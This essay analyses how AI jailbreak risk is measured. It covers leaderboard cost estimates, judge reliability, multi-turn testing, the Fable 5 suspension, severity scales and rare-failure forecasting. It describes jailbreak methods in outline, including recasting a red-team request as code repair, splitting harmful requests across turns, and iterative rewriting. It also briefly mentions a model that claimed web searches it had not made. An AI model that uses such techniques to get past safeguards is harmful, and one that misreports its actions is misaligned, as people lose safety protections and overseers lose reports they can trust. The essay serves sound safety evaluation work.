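These choices greatly change the estimated price. For cyberattacks on Grok, FAR.AI's announcement gives $24, apparently from simple division. The more careful method gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the short test. The leaderboard's ranking is more reliable than its prices, because when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

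The $14,200 figure is further from a real price, because nobody found a jailbreak for that money. Timm and colleagues calculated it as if about three of the combinations had been universal, which is roughly the highest plausible number given that they found none. They conclude with 95% confidence that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find it. That is too strong, because the calculation gives an average cost, not a minimum. If 0.3% of combinations were universal, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average but would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first hundred.

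The cost for Grok and Gemini is also listed as above $14,200 for biology, where the random search found nothing on either model. The four companies charge different prices per query, so the identical figure seems to reflect the size of the test more than the strength of each model.

A different attack might also cost less. The UK Institute's automated search took months to design, then got past deployed classifiers for a few hundred dollars in queries. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so, like the UK Institute's figure, they exclude most of the skilled work.

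### FAR.AI's minimum standard

Timm and colleagues use the same collection of attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, developers should have reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Developers need only use defences that are publicly described and that other leading developers already use.

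The leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues call powerful but too expensive to run across so many combinations and requests. This is a large omission because such attacks have got past the safeguards of both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, the systems that did best on the leaderboard.

Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it, because a developer that fails has left open a weakness that its competitors have mostly closed. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which seems sensible as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that a system is secure.

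An overall count can also hide changes within a model family. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four areas. A buyer worried about pathogens would therefore judge the upgrade differently from one worried about hacking.

### Comparing small counts

Rates per thousand queries can look precise even when they rest on only a few discoveries. In Anthropic's bounties, the exchange classifier appeared to halve the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but testers had found only 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one.

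The Poisson distribution describes how much such counts vary by luck when rare events occur independently at a steady average rate. It gives these 95% intervals:

| Design | Vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |

The interval for the new design contains nearly the whole interval for the old one. Overlap doesn't prove that two rates are the same, so it is better to compare the rates directly. If the designs were equally vulnerable, we would expect the 15 discoveries to divide in proportion to the queries, with about 11.3 for the older design and 3.7 for the newer one. The newer design would then have two or fewer discoveries by chance about a quarter of the time.

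Adding the two later designs strengthens the evidence. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older design, a split at least this favourable to them would occur 4–5% of the time. That suggests real progress, but it doesn't show how much each redesign contributed.

Larger tests would help, but Anthropic would need roughly 2.4 million queries against each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the older design's rate.

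Even these calculations are optimistic, because discoveries in a bounty aren't independent. One gifted tester may find several flaws, and one flaw can suggest another. The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. If a tester's useless script sends another 100,000 requests overnight, the number of discoveries per query falls although the system is no safer.

Expert hours avoid that problem, but most reported times are for a single success. If jailbreaks occurred at random at a steady rate, one success after six hours would be consistent with an average of about 1.6 to 240 hours. Luck alone could explain why the UK Institute took six hours on one model and seven on another. Large differences are more informative when the same team does the work. Davies reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

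### How judges change the result

Each of these measures is only as reliable as the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used a fast automated scorer to flag apparent successes, and a panel of five judge models then reviewed only those attempts. The panel rejected between 6% and 84% of them, depending on the campaign.

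The 84% came from iterative rewriting against Opus 4.8, where the panel confirmed 333 of roughly 2,150 flagged attempts. Without the panel, the success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.7%. Rewriting would also have looked three times as effective as tree search, although tree search had a slightly higher confirmed success rate.

Repeated attempts may explain much of this. The rewriting attack could produce up to 96 answers to a request, and it stopped when the scorer flagged one as harmful. If the scorer independently misjudged just 1% of harmless answers, it would have a 62% chance of flagging at least one of 96 harmless answers. A scorer that is accurate enough for single attempts can therefore be too unreliable to measure success over many attempts.

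The 6% came from tree search against Fable 5.1, where Franco used a different model as the scorer. Some of the variation between campaigns may therefore come from the scorers rather than the attacks.

Harm ratings also varied between the judges on the panel. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged attempts harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% harmful. Which model looks weakest depends on the number of votes required.

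| Votes needed to count a success | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 does worst if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 does worst under the stricter rules.

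A panel that sees only flagged attempts can remove false alarms but can't recover successes that the scorer missed. To estimate both kinds of error, Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers. Their automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks, and it missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology.

Because the judge misses some successful attacks, FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak is stricter than it looks. If the judge made errors at these rates on every request, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The real effect is probably less uniform, but Grok and Gemini may well have had more universal jailbreaks than the leaderboard shows. There is less evidence that the judge missed successes on the stronger models. The human reviewers found no jailbreaks among 200 randomly chosen answers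 from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, though both models are older than those on the leaderboard.

Human labellers also make mistakes. Reviewers rechecked the 84 answers where the judge and the first human label disagreed, without knowing either verdict, and reversed 18 of the human labels.

Judges also need to read the whole answer, because the first line can make a successful attack look like a failure. In a small manual check, Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed successes opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. For example, the model might decline to help with emotional abuse and then list the requested tactics as warning signs.

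### What single prompts and refusal rates miss

Even a perfect judge would give a misleading result if the test contained the wrong questions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) makes recommendations based on the company's own experience. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the post's main example against single-prompt tests, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the conversation as a whole suggests that the user is looking for someone to exploit.

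Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This is closer to real misuse than a fixed list of questions, but it makes the failure rate depend on the length of the conversation. If a model had an independent 2% chance of going wrong at each turn, it would fail 18% of ten-turn conversations and 64% of fifty-turn ones. Two companies that use this rule can compare their results only if they also use conversations of similar length.

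The romance scam is one example and doesn't show how often single-prompt tests mislead. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) gives a better idea by comparing attack success in single-turn and multi-turn tests. The difference ranged from −34.74 percentage points for Nova Lite to +55.25 for Gemini 3 Pro. Positive figures presumably mean that multi-turn attacks succeeded more often. If so, testers can't correct a single-turn result by adding a fixed amount, because some models resist attacks less well in longer conversations and others resist them better. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding such problems.

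The UK AI Security Institute tested how much AI models help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating chief executives. Splitting a request into harmless-looking questions got more help, but the models still gave little practical assistance with complex crimes compared with an ordinary web search. A multi-turn test can therefore reveal a real safeguard failure without showing that it helps criminals much.

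Refusal rates have a different weakness, because refusing is sometimes the wrong response. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a test that counts refusals. But Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic considers it a failure to decline to engage with someone in crisis, who may need support and directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate questions while withholding details that would make harm easier. A test that sorts answers into refusals and non-refusals can't measure whether a model does this.

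FAR.AI's judge avoids part of the problem by checking for harmful content instead of counting refusals. But FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks systems only on resistance to attack, so a system that blocked every message would tie for first place. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduces an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with one that checks whether systems still refuse under common attack techniques.

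If one score combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, a model could make up for weaker refusals by answering more harmless questions. A company choosing a model for a school might accept many unnecessary refusals, while a hospital might not, so both would learn more from seeing the two rates separately.

Anthropic also advises researchers not to test through the API if they want to measure risk in a consumer chatbot. FAR.AI tested all its models through their APIs, so its rankings may not hold for the companies' chat apps.

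## How serious is one successful jailbreak?

Most tests count every successful jailbreak equally, whether the attacker gets a rude poem or a working cyberattack. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about how serious one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic and then the Frontier Model Forum later proposed scales for grading jailbreaks. Both scales depend mainly on capability gain, which is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available.

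### The suspension of Fable 5

In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned that someone probably would eventually.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to keep users from accessing those abilities.

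Amazon's researchers used an apparently simple technique to get past these safeguards. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that they recast a red-teaming exercise as a request to repair code. Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

After learning of Amazon's report, the government issued an export-control directive on the afternoon of 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

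On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

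### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but argued that it gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7 is the most persuasive comparison because it is an open model, so an attacker can run a copy that no company monitors.

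The comparison would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how often each model succeeded and how much help it received. A model that finds a flaw on its first attempt is much more useful than one that finds it on its fiftieth, or lists it among forty false alarms. A weaker model may also find a known flaw easily once someone shows it the right file.

The Amazon researchers' technique may also be able to get more from Fable 5 than they got with it. If they tried it only on code with vulnerabilities that are easy to find, weaker models would match the results even if the technique had removed every safeguard. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its public account doesn't describe a test on code whose flaws weaker models miss. Such a test would be the best way to find out what the technique can do.

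Anthropic called the jailbreak "minor", meaning that it unlocked only requests that are probably harmless and that the classifiers block as a safety margin. This description fits finding simple vulnerabilities better than writing the exploit, because Anthropic counts exploit development as high-risk work that the classifiers should block. By that standard, the classifiers failed, although the failure did little harm if Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. Anthropic's statement on the day of the suspension mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

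### The case for acting

The government has given much less detail. According to Anthropic, the directive cited national security authorities without explaining the concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence. In a letter about the partial return of Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. Those developments help explain why the government relented, but they don't explain its original decision to act.

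Officials still had a reasonable case for acting, given what they knew. Anthropic had said the underlying model was exceptionally good at cyberattacks, and only safeguards kept the public from using it for them. Within three days of launch, officials had evidence that a simple change of wording could get past those safeguards, and they couldn't yet know how much further the technique would go. Techzine also repeats a claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems for the National Security Agency "not in weeks, but in hours". If that is true, officials had more reason than most to worry.

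However, an export control was an odd remedy, because if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a hospital in Canada would have lost access while American criminals could have kept using the jailbreak. Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most and considers the government's response disproportionate, though it says it knows few of the details.

Anthropic also objected that all safeguards in the industry have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a good argument against recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak, but a weaker one against a rule that covers only models whose hidden abilities far exceed anything the public can already use, which is how Anthropic described Mythos. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process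 based on technical facts.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the jailbreak did little to help attackers. The government's decision is easier to defend as a brief precaution while someone ran the comparisons than as a response to the results.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.) A grader scores each jailbreak on four questions:

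- **Capability gain:** How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or results that greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to pick the few good answers from many bad ones.
- **Breadth:** How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
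- **Ease of weaponisation:** How little work and skill with language models does someone need to turn the known technique into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? One that is already public gets the full score.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Addition suits this scale because Anthropic wants each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding points should multiply the risk. If each extra point triples the risk, for example, two points for gain and one for breadth multiply it by 3² × 3¹ = 3³, or 27.

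A score of zero multiplies the risk by 3⁰, which is 1, so a jailbreak with no capability gain could still score points for being broad, easy and public. Anthropic therefore stops the scoring when capability gain is zero and grades the jailbreak CJS-0, the lowest grade. Amazon's technique would get this grade based on Anthropic's account of it, even though it was apparently easy to find and use.

Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix or reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

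### The Frontier Model Forum's scale

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December. In the meantime, the Forum advises against relying on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

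This framework scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The combined score leads to a final rating from low to critical. If capability gain scores zero, the developer should still deal with the jailbreak, but ordinary policies and security ratings are enough.

A hypothetical jailbreak shows how the two scales work. Suppose a team spends three months and a large computing budget finding a technique that makes a model write an expert-quality exploit for one unpatched vulnerability. The exploit is as good as the one the model would write without safeguards. The technique works on nothing else, but even a novice who has the instructions only needs to send a single message to get the exploit. The team tells only the developer about the technique.

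| Component | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the highest score | 3, the highest score |
| Breadth or scope | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of use | High | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 0 |

The Forum's scores total 6 out of a possible 12. If someone posts the technique online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9, even though the model hasn't changed. On Anthropic's scale, a grader could also raise the level if the vulnerable software ran on millions of servers, because it would matter less that the technique is narrow.

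The scales might disagree if the team had found the technique in an afternoon on a laptop. The Forum gives a zero for discovery when an attacker needs a lot of money, special access or unusual infrastructure, so this technique would presumably score higher. Anthropic's draft gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, but zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Both descriptions would fit this technique, but the full score seems right because someone else could soon find it too.

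Simply adding the scores can also produce strange rankings. On the Forum's scale, a well-known trick that gives a novice slight help with many kinds of attack could score 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. A secret technique that unlocks the model's full abilities against one target, but needs constant expert guidance, could score only 3. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which may be meant to prevent such rankings.

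Publishing severity and likelihood separately would avoid some of this confusion. In software security, CVSS already rates how severe a flaw is, while EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from both. A developer might need to fix a severe but secret jailbreak before anyone else finds it, whereas a mild public one could wait for the next routine update.

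### Scoring a jailbreak without capability gain

Capability gain isn't the only possible basis for a scale. The score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty for AI models, runs from 0 to 10 and leaves it out:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

Here V is the share of companies whose models the technique works on, M is the share of models it works on, R is the share of subjects an attacker can adapt it to, and F is the quality of the answers it produces. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 when it works on models from three of five companies and on seven of ten models overall, an attacker can adapt it to two of three subjects, and its answers are of 80% quality.

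This is a useful way to compare how well techniques defeat safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much the answers help an attacker. A technique could score highly by getting every company's model to give facts found in a public library book, which Anthropic and the Forum would not count as a capability gain.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell vulnerability to show how the date can change a jailbreak's grade. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, free logging software that a huge number of programs use. It became public in December 2021, and attackers could use it to take control of other people's servers.

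If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe, because the attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of computers that nobody knew how to defend. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today is graded CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing.

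This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but an old grade can't show how dangerous a jailbreak is now or how well the safeguards worked. If a developer's classifiers missed the same request in 2021 and 2026, the two failures would be the same but get very different grades. Developers should record the date and the tools used for comparison with each grade, and separately count all safeguard failures, regardless of capability gain.

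A moving baseline can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, helps an attacker 20% more than the best tool already available. Each jailbreak would seem to add only a little, but after five models the attacker would have about two and a half times as much help as at the start. Also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date would reveal the increase.

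The choice of tools is contentious too. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum's baseline covers black-market services and AI models with fewer safeguards. One company's careless release could therefore lower the grades given to jailbreaks of other companies' models. Those grades would be accurate, since attackers could use the careless company's model, but they would give the other companies less reason to fix their own models. FAR.AI similarly argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model.

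These problems were known before the Fable 5 dispute. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might need to agree on common practices. Even with a shared scale, companies won't grade a jailbreak consistently if one compares it with free software and another with the best commercial model.

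### Who decides the grade?

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models has an obvious reason to be lenient, especially if a high grade might lead to another suspension. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but contest their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI would benefit if outside testers had more influence, but Gleave also has direct experience of the problem.

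Anthropic's draft deserves particular scrutiny because the company wrote it just after losing access to its own product, and the jailbreak that led to the loss would probably get the draft's lowest grade. Techzine sees the draft as an attempt to write the rules for the whole industry. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's version "strikingly similar" but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped to write it. These concerns don't discredit capability gain as a criterion, but someone other than the developer should check the comparison with weaker models, since one judgement of "no gain" ends the scoring.

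The amount of evidence behind that judgement has varied. For Amazon's technique, Anthropic at least ran the weaker models. When it later dismissed four working exploits from Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1, it relied on its expectation that weaker models would produce similar results. A scale that requires graders to show the comparison with weaker models would make it harder to dismiss exploits on expectation alone.

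Government testers could provide a check. Anthropic has promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response for testing. It also reports that CAISI's researchers consider both the old and new safeguards for Fable 5 "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging, but it is an opinion of the safeguards as a whole, not a grade for one jailbreak, and it would carry more weight if CAISI published its tests.

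### When minor findings combine

If a harmful project has several steps, a jailbreak that helps a little with each one can make a large difference overall. Suppose an attacker using existing tools has a 50% chance of completing each of five independent steps, and a jailbreak raises this to 70%. The chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 17%, more than a fivefold increase. A grader who looked at only one step would see a modest improvement and underestimate how much the jailbreak helps with the whole project.

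Different jailbreaks can also cover different steps, with one revealing a vulnerability and another helping to write the exploit. Anthropic's draft lets graders raise the level when a jailbreak combines with other unresolved findings to create a materially greater risk. But under the draft, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, and it isn't clear whether a finding graded CJS-0 can be raised later. If it can't, two jailbreaks that are useless separately but dangerous together might both stay at CJS-0. Developers should keep such findings on record and grade likely combinations as single jailbreaks.

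Even a good record will miss combinations involving another company's model or a jailbreak that nobody has reported. It may also miss the effect of whatever the model is connected to, which neither scale scores separately. Kumari reports that Microsoft judges an incident's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to information, rather than by the technique alone. A business that uses someone else's model may therefore need to regrade a jailbreak for its own system, because the developer's grade can't account for the access the business has given the model.

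## Should an evaluation weight typical cases or rare failures?

Testers have to divide their effort between everyday conversations and failures that may never happen. The right balance depends on how a failure would come about. Its frequency in ordinary use matters a great deal if users would run into it by accident, but is a poor guide if an attacker would have to search for it. In that case, testers should ask what resources the search would take and how much harm the attacker could do by reusing the result.

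### Failures that happen by accident

Suppose the novel assistant reveals an ending by mistake once in every million questions. A test of 1,000 questions has about a 0.1% chance of catching this. But if customers ask ten million questions, the developer should expect about ten leaks, with less than a 0.01% chance of none.

Whether ten leaks matter depends on how bad each one is:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × harm per failure

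Ten spoiled novels are a minor nuisance, but ten fatal overdoses caused by an assistant's medical advice would be a disaster, and the developer should be willing to run several million test questions to find the fault. If an evaluation multiplies each failure's frequency by its harm, a failure that is a thousand times rarer than another but a thousand times as harmful gets the same weight. This formula doesn't favour typical cases, but small tests do, because they seldom contain the rare ones.

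### Failures that someone searches for

Now suppose that one strange wording makes the assistant reveal any ending, and that ordinary customers would type it about once in a billion questions. Over ten million questions, the expected number of accidental leaks is 0.01. But if an attacker spends a week finding the wording and then uses it 5,000 times, the assistant leaks 5,000 endings. A better formula for this kind of failure is:

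expected harm = chance that someone finds it × uses before the developer fixes it × harm per use

The chance that someone finds a rare failure depends on how many people are looking, how much time and money the search takes, and how much the result is worth to them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives jailbreaks as an example of inputs that were very rare in training but can become much more common when someone chooses them deliberately.

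Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice. This is a good reason not to count such failures as likely accidents, but a weaker reason to ignore them in a red-team exercise, because attackers search too and can probably find a failure that testers can find in an afternoon.

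An accidental failure can also become an attack. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, about ten customers will see it in ten million uses, and any of them might post the question that produced it. Thousands of people can then reproduce the failure if that question always causes it, but they gain much less if the failure was random and seldom recurs.

Confusing the two formulas can make a system look far more dangerous than it is. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* argues that at millions of interactions per day, success rates like the ones it found mean a steady stream of harmful outputs. But those rates are shares of attacks, not of all interactions. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 8.19% of the time. If one request in 10,000 were such an attack, about eight requests per million would get a harmful answer. That could still be too many,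 but applying the 8.19% rate to all requests would give 81,900 per million.

### Two systems and three ways to rank them

Two hypothetical assistants each answer ten million questions a year. Assistant A has many narrow weaknesses, which lead to 1,000 harmful answers a year, each doing one unit of harm. Assistant B gives only ten such answers a year, but it also has a universal jailbreak. A skilled team would need months to find the jailbreak, and could then use it to do 100,000 units of harm before the developer fixed it.

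| Criterion | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm per million ordinary questions | 100 | 1 | B |
| Harm from the worst failure | 1 | 100,000 | A |
| Expected harm per year, if the chance of someone finding the jailbreak is 0.1% | 1,000 | 110 | B |
| Expected harm per year, if that chance is 5% | 1,000 | 5,010 | A |

B has lower average harm because the jailbreak never appears in ordinary questions. But A has the less harmful worst case, and would even if the jailbreak took ten years to find. A developer judged only on the worst case therefore gets no credit for making an attack harder.

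In principle, expected harm is the best of the three measures because it accounts for both how difficult an attack is and its consequences. The two systems have the same expected harm if the chance of someone finding the jailbreak is 0.99% a year, but that chance is very hard to measure. A few weeks of red-teaming that don't turn up the jailbreak can't distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 5% chance, especially if real attackers have more time or different skills.

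Quick repairs also change the ranking. If the harm from B's jailbreak builds up evenly over 100 days and the developer fixes it after five, the total harm falls to 5,000 units. B is then better unless the chance of discovery is above about 20%. A quick repair doesn't help if the attacker needs only one answer to do all the damage.

Weighting failures by severity can reverse real rankings too. In the two attack families that Franco ran on every model, Opus 4.8 failed less often overall than Fable 5.1 (5.76% against 8.19%), but about twice as often on child safety (10.78% against 5.02%). If an evaluator based 30% of the score on child safety and 70% on the overall rate, the two models would be almost level. With more weight on child safety, Fable 5.1 would rank higher.

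### Replaying ordinary conversations

The most direct way to estimate accidental failures is to try a new model on conversations people have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A second model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic.

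Among problems whose real frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's older test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%. This is strong evidence that a collection of hard cases can mislead a developer about ordinary use.

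The method's estimates of the rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst miss involved "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which they may be able to fix.

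Even a realistic simulation can be too small to catch rare failures. As the researchers acknowledge, a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing at least once is about 9.5%.

The method is also of little use against attackers. Old conversations contain attacks on the old model, but attackers have not yet had a chance to adapt to the new one. The ChatGPT study left out API traffic, through which an attacker could automate the search for attacks that work.

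### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict failures that don't appear in a test. They reason that a model that refuses a question once might still give a harmful answer if asked again. If testers ask one question 10,000 times and get three harmful answers, the question has an elicitation probability of 0.03%. If they asked it only once, they would almost certainly get a refusal and wouldn't learn how close the model came to failing.

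The next step is to measure how this probability rises among the most dangerous questions. Suppose in a test of the novel assistant, one question in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of revealing an ending, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will keep shrinking by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of questions.

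| Number of questions | Forecast for the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

In symbols, if one question in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n), then:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

The researchers estimate the constants C and b from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect this pattern in many kinds of data, but it doesn't guarantee the pattern for a particular model.

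Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

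With a factor-of-ten margin of error, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but it is still much more informative than a test report that lists 900 refusals. The method can also reveal risk that is spread across many questions. If 100,000 questions each have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the developer should expect about ten harmful answers, even though no single question reliably produces one.

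Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because this requires little compute, but a harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

The more serious limitation is that the forecast applies only if later questions come from the same source as the test questions. An attacker who reads each refusal and changes her approach breaks this assumption, and she may invent a new sort of question that the forecast doesn't cover.

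Jones and colleagues also forecast to at most 1,000 times the size of their tests. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, but in one of their experiments it tended to overestimate, and the error grew with the length of the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds the mathematical objection that fitting a line to a fixed number of top scores leaves a bias even when the data have exactly the shape the method assumes.

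### Estimating a failure without waiting for it

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied a simpler problem where they could check the answers. They fed random strings of text to three very small language models and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token. To measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times for each type of text. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

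One approach, importance sampling, is to test the inputs most likely to cause the failure more often than they occur in real use, then correct the measured failure rate for the difference. Suppose the novel assistant leaks endings only when customers write in Welsh. One question in 100,000 is in Welsh, and a tenth of those cause a leak, so the true rate is one in a million. A tester who writes half her questions in Welsh will see leaks in 5% of her test. She has made Welsh 50,000 times as common as it is in real use, so she divides 5% by 50,000 and gets one in a million.

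Importance sampling weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often the input occurs in reality and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. This gives the right failure rate on average, but a tester who never thinks to try Welsh will probably report a rate of zero for failures that occur only in Welsh. Red-teaming and importance sampling both depend on finding the failure first, and importance sampling also requires knowing how common the input is.

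The other approach uses the model's internal activations. Suppose a leak requires two unusual internal conditions, each occurring in one question in 1,000. A tester who has seen each condition separately can multiply the rates and estimate one leak per million questions without seeing a leak. Wu and Hilton's best method of this kind recombines parts of the activations from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is wrong if the two conditions tend to occur together, because the method treats them as independent.

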